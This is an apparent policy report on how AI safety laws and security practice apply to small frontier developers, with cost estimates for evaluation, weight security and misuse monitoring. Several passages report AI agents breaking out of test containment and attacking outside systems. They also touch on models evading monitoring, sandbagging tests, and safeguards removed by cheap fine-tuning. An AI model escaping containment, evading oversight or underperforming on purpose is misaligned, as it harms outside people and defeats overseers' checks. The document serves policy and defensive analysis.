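OpenAI was trying to find out what its model could do, which is the most awkward detail for an awareness-first approach. It had deliberately switched off some safeguards because testing with them on would have understated the model's abilities. The accounting firm can list its laptops without putting another company at risk, but a developer that tests for dangerous capabilities has to contain the model during the test, which makes the first step more expensive.

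OpenAI still controlled the main model's weights, so it could at least secure the model afterwards. It said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model.

### How well the remedies work

A small firm can follow plenty of tested advice to improve its cybersecurity. The NIS2 recital reproduced in *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026) lists software updates, secure device settings, network segmentation and access management among the basic practices. Updates often cost nothing and can run automatically. The evidence isn't perfect, as the disappointing trials of phishing training show, but a firm can at least use it to choose technical controls over more online training.

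A developer can try to prevent misuse of its model by testing it, training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users ask and monitoring their accounts. But evaluators can miss a capability that a user later finds, and users may find ways around the refusals. These measures have no equivalent of the UK's Cyber Essentials certificate, for which there are years of insurance data, though the data are imperfect.

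In Gordon and Loeb's formula, a less effective remedy has a lower *a*, so each euro spent reduces the risk by less. The table repeats the earlier calculation with different values of *a*.

| Spending needed to halve the risk | Best spending if the firm counts only its own €40,000 | Best spending if it counts all €4 million |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 (*a* = 0.001) | €5,300 | €62,200 |
| €10,000 (*a* = 0.0001) | €10,000 | €190,000 |
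| €100,000 (*a* = 0.00001) | €0 | €532,000 |

At first, a less effective remedy leads the firm to spend more, because the same protection costs more. Once halving the risk costs €100,000, the firm stops spending, although society would want it to spend more than half a million euros. Capability safeguards could be anywhere in this table. Nobody seems to have measured *a* for them, and it probably differs between, for example, a filter for questions about biology and a test for loss of control.

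Another function in Gordon and Loeb's paper makes highly vulnerable information very expensive to protect. In one of their examples, the firm should spend nothing if an attack would succeed more than about 70% of the time. A developer could apply the same reasoning to an open-weight model. If users can remove its safeguards with some further training, slightly better safeguards may achieve little, and the main decision is whether to publish the weights. A law that only required "proportionate safeguards" could lead such a developer to spend its money on safeguards that users can remove.

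*Catastrophic Liability* describes some commentators as thinking that the controls used in other safety-critical industries need only minor changes to apply to frontier AI. That seems plausible for management duties, such as naming a responsible person or keeping records, but much less so for technical measures. NIS2 can require firms to use backups because people know what backups do, while a similar list for dangerous capabilities would include measures whose effects are still uncertain.

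### Protecting the weights

Ordinary IT security applies almost unchanged to protecting a model's weights. Weights are files, and a thief can get them with a stolen password or through an unpatched server. A small developer can list every copy, limit who can open them, require multi-factor authentication and set an alert for unusually large transfers. These steps cost little compared with training a model.

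A developer that sells access to a closed model has a strong interest in protecting the weights, because they may be its most valuable asset. The gap between private and public interest is therefore smaller than for other safeguards, but it remains because a stolen model could hurt outsiders far more than it hurts the firm.

A developer of open models has less to protect, since it plans to publish the weights. But security still matters before release, because if someone steals the weights during testing, delaying or cancelling the release won't stop the thief from using them.

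Suppliers may hold copies of the model too. Prime Intellect managed the computers on which Arcee trained Trinity Large, so Arcee's passwords were only part of the model's protection. NIS2's duty to consider direct suppliers' security would fit this situation well.

The same measures help contain a model during testing. After an earlier break-in by its agents, OpenAI removed a login that many research tasks had shared. Its plans after the Hugging Face attack include tighter network access, stronger isolation of running programs, regular automated security tests and better alerts. Most of these measures would be familiar to a security officer at an ordinary company. Unusually, though, the intruder may be a program the developer started itself, so a firewall that only keeps outsiders out isn't enough.

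Good IT security can't make a released model safe, because a customer with a valid account doesn't need to steal anything.

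## How do current AI laws treat small developers?

The EU and three American states now have laws on the dangers of frontier models themselves. In all of them, the main trigger is the amount of computation used in training, regardless of how few staff the developer has.

The laws differ widely in what they require of a small developer that has crossed the threshold. The EU cuts some of the developer's paperwork but still expects a full assessment of its model's risks. California, New York and Illinois reserve most safety duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

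Suppose a laboratory with 40 staff and annual sales of €8 million trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the price Arcee paid for computation, the run would cost about $300 million, which the laboratory would have to raise from investors. In the EU, it would have almost the same safety duties as Google, but in the three states it would have none because their threshold is ten times the EU's.

### The EU's threshold

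The EU's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

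The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The 40-person laboratory would probably know from its training plan, so the two weeks could start before training begins.

A developer can contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that the model, because of its own characteristics, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It might show, for example, that the training run went badly and the model does poorly on every relevant test. The laboratory couldn't rely on having only 40 staff, because staff size isn't a characteristic of the model. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the strict duties apply.

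The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it has to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute, or related figures such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
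- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- its number of registered end-users

The criteria for designation don't include the developer's staff or revenue, so designation is the closest thing in AI law to the NIS2 triggers that apply regardless of size. A plausible candidate is a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index despite being below the threshold. Designation has the same weakness as the NIS2 triggers, because it has no effect until somebody notices the model.

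A less obvious problem is that the standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve. By the time an open model catches up with a leading closed one, newer models can do more. A model that could build cyberattacks as well as last year's leader might not "match or exceed" this year's, even though the attacks would be just as harmful. The compute threshold stays fixed unless the Commission amends it, so it would still cover such a model if the training run was large enough.

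Under guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model normally takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the 40-person laboratory downloaded a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it could use almost 10²⁵ FLOP for further training before it reached that threshold. The threshold spares many small firms that make minor changes from these duties, but it could also miss a small change with a large effect, such as training that removes a model's refusals.

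Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article has no exemption for small firms.

### Relief for small firms in the Code of Practice

Most of the detail is in the EU's Code of Practice. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), has ten commitments that turn the duties in Article 55 into specific steps. Independent experts drafted the Code, and signing it is voluntary for developers.

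The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, from Google and OpenAI to much smaller companies such as the French start-up Pleias. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Arcee, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai aren't on the list. A developer that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the AI Act.

The Code offers relief to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and to small mid-caps. The table shows how it changes their duties.

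| Subject | Other signatories | SMEs and small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of systemic risk | A board committee or an independent body | Mainly one board member |
| Support and monitoring of risk work | An executive who isn't also responsible for research or products | At least one executive, with no stated ban on other roles |
| Assurance that the process works | A person such as a chief audit executive, backed by internal audit | A periodic review by the board |
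| Report on the model to the AI Office | Full detail | Less detail, as far as size and capacity make this necessary |
| Outside evaluators | The developer finds and equips them | The same, but the firm may ask the AI Office for help |

The first three rows come from Measure 8.1, which covers who in the company is responsible for risk. They make sense for a firm of 40 people, which may have a three-person board and no internal auditors. But they also remove a check, because the head of research could also be the executive who monitors whether research is taking too many risks. The Code rules this out for larger developers.

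The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Measure 3.5 and Appendix 3.5 of the Code, small firms may contact it about giving outside researchers access to a released model, and about independent evaluation. The Office "may provide support or resources" but doesn't have to. The Code sets no budget and doesn't specify what help the Office would provide.

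The commitments only let a small firm give less detail in its report. Recital (h) goes further, suggesting that small firms may be exempt from some reporting commitments. It refers to Article 56(5) of the Act, under which reporting should reflect differences in size and capacity. Both the recital and Article 56(5) are about reporting, so neither gives the laboratory a reason to skip a test.

### What the Code still requires of them

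The 40-person laboratory would have to do the same risk assessment as any other signatory. It would first identify the systemic risks from its model, always including the four named in the Code, such as cyber offence and loss of control. It would then write scenarios for how each one could cause harm.

The laboratory then evaluates the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The evaluators must bring out the model's full capabilities, using at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it, and guard against the model deliberately doing badly on a test. The laboratory uses the results and other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be.

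Finally, the laboratory decides whether the risks are acceptable. It needs measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and it must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If the risks are too high, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

These steps are no shorter for a small company. The Code suggests that evaluators should have a doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years of work in a relevant field. Four specialists, one for each listed risk, would make up a tenth of the laboratory's staff. It could hire contractors instead, but the Code normally requires independent outside evaluators in addition to the developer's own team.

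A laboratory that can't find outside evaluators may go ahead without them if it has searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the lack of an outside check as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is fair to a small developer turned away by evaluators who are busy with larger clients, though it could become common if evaluators are scarce.

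All developers have the same deadlines for reporting incidents, and the deadlines depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

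An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fall under the five-day limit if the Code applies to the model. The Code may not apply to a research model that the developer never intends to release, because the AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market.

The security commitment is more flexible. The Code lists measures such as multi-factor authentication, a register of every copy of the weights, and background checks on people with access to them. A developer of any size can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the substitution in its report. This is much like using a compensating measure under NIS2.

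The goal requires a developer to plan for insider threats and for an outside team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the attack. A laboratory with 40 staff probably has fewer than ten security specialists.

The whole security commitment does not apply if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. This exempts small developers that trail the best open models. A developer that has overtaken them must meet the commitment, though its duty to protect the weights can end once it publishes them. Both forms of relief depend on how much harm a theft could add, which is a better reason to lighten a duty than headcount.

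### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Another form of relief, which also depends on the model, lets a developer skip some of the checks if its new model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed. Samwald and colleagues call the new model "similarly safe or safer" and the older one the "safe reference model".

The older model can serve as a reference if it completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its report, or if it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. In either case, the developer must have enough information about the older model and no other reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

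The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The comparison is made separately for each risk. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is far better than GLM-5.2 at building cyberattacks, so GLM-5.2 couldn't be its safe reference for cyber offence, though it might still be one for a risk that hadn't changed.

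If a model qualifies for a risk, the developer doesn't have to use independent evaluators for that risk before release or give outside researchers free access to study it afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report and the public summary. The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and explain in its report why the comparison holds. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do everything it skipped.

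For a small developer that stays behind the frontier, this could save far more work than a shorter report would. But a suitable reference model may be hard to find. The Code treats a developer as knowing enough about its own earlier models, but a new developer has none. It could use another company's model only if it had all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. Developers of open models publish the parameters, but often not the details of the training.

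A company such as Google will have a series of assessed models to compare against, so it may benefit more from this rule than the firms that most need to save money. The AI Office could reduce the imbalance by helping developers of open models share the necessary information, but the Code doesn't require the Office to do this.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act to make it easier to comply with. It took effect on 27 July 2026, ahead of the rest of the Digital Omnibus package.

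Most of its relief for small mid-caps concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. A small mid-cap can now use a simplified form for such a system's technical documentation. The company's quality management can be proportionate to its size, provided it keeps the rigour and level of protection the Act requires. If the AI Office sets up an EU-level "regulatory sandbox", where firms can test new systems under supervision, small mid-caps will also get priority access to it.

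The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It did not postpone the duties for developers of models with systemic risk.

The Omnibus changed only one paragraph, on codes of practice, in the six articles on general-purpose models (Articles 51 to 56). The Commission can no longer formally approve a code through an implementing act, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to a recital, codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption that a signatory complies. So a small laboratory that follows the Code in full could still breach the Act.

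The Omnibus has one indirect effect on frontier developers. It added definitions of "SME" and "small mid-cap" to Article 3 of the Act, and the Code takes the meaning of its terms from that article, so the definitions probably settle who can claim the Code's relief. The 40-person laboratory would qualify as a small enterprise.

Little of the relief for smaller firms reaches frontier models, as the rules on fines show. For many breaches, the Act limited fines for SMEs to a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower, and the Omnibus extended this limit to small mid-caps. But it applies only to fines under Article 99. Providers of general-purpose models face fines under Article 101 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

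The 40-person laboratory's maximum fine for breaking most of the rules on high-risk systems would be €240,000, or 3% of its turnover. The maximum for breaking the rules on systemic risk would be €15 million, almost twice its annual sales. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, but it must keep them proportionate.

### A weaker duty on AI literacy

The Omnibus also softened the Act's "AI literacy" duty, its closest equivalent to staff awareness training. Since February 2025, companies that provide AI systems or use them professionally have had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Under the new Article 4, they only have to take measures that support its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission and member states must help them, particularly SMEs, and the Commission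 must publish practical examples.

The European Union justifies the change partly by the burden on smaller enterprises, and also argues that strict obligations don't suit every kind of company. The change moves part of the work from firms to governments, as Garrone recommends for awareness of cyber threats, but the EU's stated reasons include no evidence on how well the training worked.

AI literacy in this sense is about operating and using AI systems sensibly. A laboratory could train all 40 of its staff in it and still not know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Omnibus did not change the Article 55 duty to evaluate models, which addresses that question.

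### California's two tiers

Under California's SB 53, a developer that crosses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". At Arcee's price, a training run of that size would cost about $1.5 billion. A frontier developer is "large" if it also exceeds the $500 million revenue limit, and its affiliates' revenue counts too, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Affiliates are companies that control the developer, belong to it, or share an owner with it. An investor with a minority stake normally wouldn't count as an affiliate.

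The lower tier therefore covers developers that are small only by revenue and can still afford an enormous training run.

Operations used in later fine-tuning count towards the total. The law is less clear about a start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model. The model's total includes the original training run, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used". The law most likely covers the start-up only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

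Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, also points out. For a developer in the lower tier, the report has seven items:

- the developer's website
- a way to contact the developer
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

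None of these items requires the developer to test the model for dangerous capabilities. A small developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it can comply by making no statement.

Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, when they use outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased weights. Their transparency reports must include summaries of their risk assessments. They must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. They must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

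Developers in both tiers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm is "catastrophic" if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

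A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can meet the definition even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and doesn't happen during an evaluation designed to bring it out. Most break-ins by an AI agent that caused only moderate damage would fall outside the definition. NIS2, by contrast, requires an 8-person DNS provider to report an outage of more than 30 minutes.

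SB 53 also protects whistleblowers at developers in both tiers, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A small developer with no one in such a role might have no employees covered by SB 53's protection, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect its staff.

SB 53's enforcement section has a more serious gap, because its civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers. If a developer with $400 million in revenue failed to report an incident, the attorney general couldn't seek a penalty under this section. SB 53 leaves other laws in place, and one of them might apply. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue a developer in either tier.

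SB 53 offers small developers little practical help with safety. It creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power, but only if the legislature funds it. CalCompute could help a small laboratory train or study models, but the law doesn't require it to provide safety tests.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally measured a developer's size by its spending on computing. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A start-up with rich investors and no sales could have met that test.

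Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed on amendments that bring it close to California's law, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The revised Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

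The law now has two tiers, with the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. These developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The start-up with rich investors and no sales would now be in the lower tier, if the law covered it at all.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act still differs from California's law in a few important ways. New York sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident, and its Department of Financial Services can write further rules as well as enforce the Act, so the duties could become more detailed without a new law. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

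Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law uses nearly the same definitions and thresholds as those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must publish transparency reports for new frontier models, but most duties fall on those with more than $500 million in revenue (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

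Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to have independent audits, which start in 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes this requirement as going further than other states' laws. The requirement also widens the gap between the tiers, because a smaller developer could release a similar model without an outside auditor reviewing its safety work.

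The rest of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, except for some other duties that also start in 2028. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

### The four laws compared

In the table, "small" means an SME or small mid-cap in the EU, and a frontier developer at or below the revenue limit in the American states.

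| Law | Trigger | Size test | What small developers must still do | What they are spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption), or designation by the Commission | Staff, plus turnover or balance sheet | Full risk assessment, safeguards, security, incident reports | Some detail in reports, a board committee, an internal audit function |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | Basic transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, published risk assessments, the Act's civil penalties |
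| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | Broadly as in California, with faster incident reports | Safety framework and other duties of large developers |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | Broadly as in California | Safety framework, independent audits |

The EU lets small firms document and organise their safety work differently, while American laws largely exempt them from doing it. For example, a developer with $300 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have to test the model for dangerous capabilities before selling it in the EU, but not before selling it in California.

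A developer that sells in both California and the EU would probably test its model once and release it in both, so Californians might benefit from the EU's rules. But a developer that avoids the EU would escape those rules.

Federal law doesn't fill the gap. In late 2026, members of Congress were discussing the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, but Congress had passed none of them. A federal law could displace some state rules. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own.

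All four laws could fail to cover a capable model that took relatively little compute to train. Kimi K2.5, for example, is below every compute threshold in the table. Only the EU can designate a model that falls below its threshold, and the American states would have to change their definitions to cover one.

California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it acknowledged in SB 53 that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be needed. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

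The instructions for that review are more flexible than the current tests. According to AGORA's text, the department must consider how to make the "large" category fit "well-resourced" developers, which could include a company with plenty of investment and few sales. It must also consider whether a firm can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass another law to set a new threshold.

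## What would the seven steps ask of a small AI developer?

Most of Garrone's seven steps would cost a small AI developer little more than they cost an accounting firm. The exception is the first step, awareness. An accounting firm can list its laptops and accounts in an afternoon, but an AI developer also has to find out what its model can do, and an outside evaluator could charge several hundred thousand dollars for that.

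Suppose a firm of 15 people downloads GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, and trains it further to find and repair flaws in hospital software. The firm sells access through its own online service and hopes to publish the new weights later. Its training run is small, so current AI laws would probably require it to do almost no testing of the model. Like most of the firms Garrone had in mind, it would take the seven steps by choice.

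The translation in the table is an inference, not part of Garrone's paper. The first-year staff times are rough guesses, because nobody seems to have published figures for a firm like this.

| Step | What transfers | What the firm must add | Staff days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness and visibility | List of computers, accounts and users | List of model versions, copies of the weights and people with access; dangerous-capability evaluation | 42 |
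| 2. Human behaviour | Phishing reminders, basic training | Rules for dangerous outputs; a route for raising concerns | 5 |
| 3. Access control | Multi-factor authentication, least privilege | Limits on who can copy or publish weights | 5 |
| 4. System hygiene | Updates, secure settings | Isolated machines for testing | 10 |
| 5. Data protection | Encryption, permissions | Screening of training data; locked storage for test results | 10 |
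| 6. Detection and response | Login alerts, a list of whom to call | Monitoring for misuse; incident reports | 60 |
| 7. Continuous review | Drills, supplier checks | New tests after each material change | 20 |

The total is 152 days. If each person works 220 days a year, that is 4.6% of the firm's working time, or about 70% of one full-time job. The evaluation (40 days) and the monitoring (60 days) make up about two-thirds of the total.

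### Finding out what the model can do

The inventory is the easy part. The firm lists every version of the model, where it keeps each copy of the weights, and who can open, change or publish them. This should turn up things like a forgotten copy on a rented server.

For the evaluation, the firm should test three models: the original GLM-5.3, its own version, and its own version with the refusals trained away. Comparing the first two shows whether the firm's training has made the model more dangerous or accidentally damaged Z.ai's safeguards. Such damage can happen even with harmless training data, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

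The third model shows what a malicious user could get if the firm published the weights. It should be cheap to make. Casper and colleagues write that even if a model can resist thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. However, attackers can vary the training data and settings in many ways, so safeguards that survive one attempt may fail against another.

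Many tests are free to download. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe inspect_evals, a collection of more than 70 tests that the UK's AISI funds. Running one costs between about $1 and $1,265. A model can give different answers to the same question, so Abbas and colleagues warn against trusting a single run. If the firm ran ten of the most expensive tests three times on each of the three models, it would pay:

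10 × 3 × 3 × $1,265 ≈ $114,000

The real bill would probably be much lower, because many tests cost less. But these are 2025 prices, and newer models can work for longer on each task, which costs more.

The collection has categories for cybersecurity and safeguards but none for biological weapons. A general hacking test might also fail to measure skill at finding flaws in hospital software, which is what this firm is trying to improve. Abbas and colleagues give their volunteers five weeks to turn a published test into working code. Designing a new test for hospital systems would probably take at least as long, adding 25 days or more to the figure in the table.

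Outside evaluation costs much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates "with very high uncertainty" that a basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. If the 15-person firm spends $3 million a year, the basic audit would take 10% to 20% of its budget. The paper recommends at least a basic audit for frontier AI in general, which it defines as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. That would probably include this firm's model.

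(An older estimate, cited in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), puts the cost of complying with the EU AI Act at up to €400,000 for some types of AI system. The amount is similar, but it covers different duties.)

For that price, the firm would get fairly modest assurance. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, a basic audit concludes that evaluators with three weeks of access found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit can detect dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests, but not those that take unusual skill to bring out or anything the company deliberately hides.

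The firm also needs somewhere safe to run the tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the task during one of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) hacking tests. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and put several teams to work on security, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) lists the main changes as tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of the tests, and a review of how AISI designs them.

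A firm of 15 can't copy all of that. It could run the tests on machines with no internet connection, which would be cheaper and safer but less realistic. It should also check that the machines are offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

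### Staff, access and system hygiene

The trials of phishing training suggest that an online course wouldn't do much for step 2. The firm's staff could instead spend an hour together on a few specific cases, such as what an engineer should do if the model produces a working attack on equipment that hospitals still use. Everyone should know whom to tell and that they must not paste the attack into the company chat.

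Anonymous reporting is difficult in such a small company because colleagues could easily guess who wrote a complaint. Staff could instead take concerns to a lawyer or an outside board member. The hour of training for 15 people adds up to two working days of staff time, and the table includes three more days for writing the rules.

Steps 3 and 4 transfer almost unchanged, because ordinary IT security also protects model weights. The firm should add a rule that two people must approve any public upload, since one mistaken upload could release the weights permanently.

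Anyone can already download GLM-5.3, so a thief who stole the firm's product would gain only what the extra training added. The test version with its refusals removed is probably the most dangerous file the firm owns. The firm should encrypt it, give access to as few people as possible, and delete it after the tests.

The firm also has to trust its supplier. Casper and colleagues point out that many people often handle an open-weight model, which creates more chances for one of them to add a hidden harmful behaviour. The firm could compare its downloaded file with Z.ai's published version in minutes. A match would show that nobody had altered the file on the way, but not that the original was harmless.

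### Training data, misuse and re-testing

Step 5 normally means protecting customers' data. An AI developer has to do that and also consider what its model could learn from the training data. Casper and colleagues describe a method for filtering out dangerous material before the main training run. The filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training. At the same rate, filtering for a $500,000 run would cost under $5,000. But the method also removed many harmless documents.

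This firm can filter only the data it adds, because GLM-5.3 has already learned from Z.ai's data. Developers find it hard to remove dangerous knowledge once a model has learned it. A security company also can't cleanly separate safe data from dangerous data, because an example that teaches the model to repair a flaw may also teach it to exploit one. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open question. The firm could leave out complete, working attacks, keep the repairs, and then test how much less useful the model had become.

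For step 6, the firm would look for signs of misuse among its customers, such as someone asking about systems they don't own. It could do this in two stages, as Anthropic did in its search for incidents. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, about 2%, and Claude then reviewed those. If the 15-person firm had 200,000 conversations a month and the same share looked suspicious, a second model would have to review about 3,800. The share could easily be ten times higher or lower for a different kind of misuse.

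Even a large company can overlook some of its records. Anthropic's earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set from runs that turned out to have internet access, and that set included one of the four incidents.

Keeping someone on duty around the clock would take 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees, which is over a quarter of this firm's staff. Software could more realistically suspend a suspicious account automatically until someone can review it in the morning, though some honest customers would lose access overnight. Automatic suspension would be a compensating measure of the kind NIS2's detailed rules allow.

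The firm can monitor misuse only while the model runs on its own service. Casper and colleagues discuss releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses before it publishes the weights. Three months on its own service would give the firm some evidence about misuse, but the people most likely to misuse the model might wait until they can download the weights.

Step 7 becomes re-testing after each material change. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that new releases and serious incidents trigger a review, and that an audit's findings lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. GLM-5.3 scored much higher than GLM-5.2 on hacking tests, which shows why re-testing is necessary.

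The word "material" is open to dispute. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a Google spokesperson, asked whether the company had published new risk evaluations, replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model.

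The 15-person firm could avoid that argument by making a list in advance: any new base model, any further training, any new tool, and any publication of weights. Tools belong on the list because they can supply information that a model lacks. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, a model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper.

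The 20 days of re-testing in the table cover four changes a year at five days each. Hiring an outside auditor for every change would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year at Brundage and colleagues' lower price range, so the firm would have to save outside audits for large changes, such as publishing the weights.

### What developers do now

No survey seems to cover companies of this size. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine much larger companies. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F for risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the best grade, a C+.

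The Future of Life Institute advised all four companies with an F to publish a full safety framework. It also found that Z.ai had no clear channel for whistleblowers. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and its evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Alibaba is very rich, so a lack of money can't explain its F.

Some smaller companies have done more by publishing safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated review, lists twelve developers that have done so, including Magic and Cohere. A published policy doesn't show how carefully a company follows it.

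Very few developers seem to test what happens when someone tampers with their models. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing harmful fine-tuning before release. OpenAI is one of the richest developers, so probably few firms of 15 people do this already.

### Where a small firm can get help

The most useful help is free software. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has funded inspect_evals and, in June 2026, released parts of the research software behind its own evaluations. The 15-person firm can also read what AISI and the US government's CAISI found when they tested GLM-5.2. But those tests came before GLM-5.3, and they can't measure what the firm's own training added.

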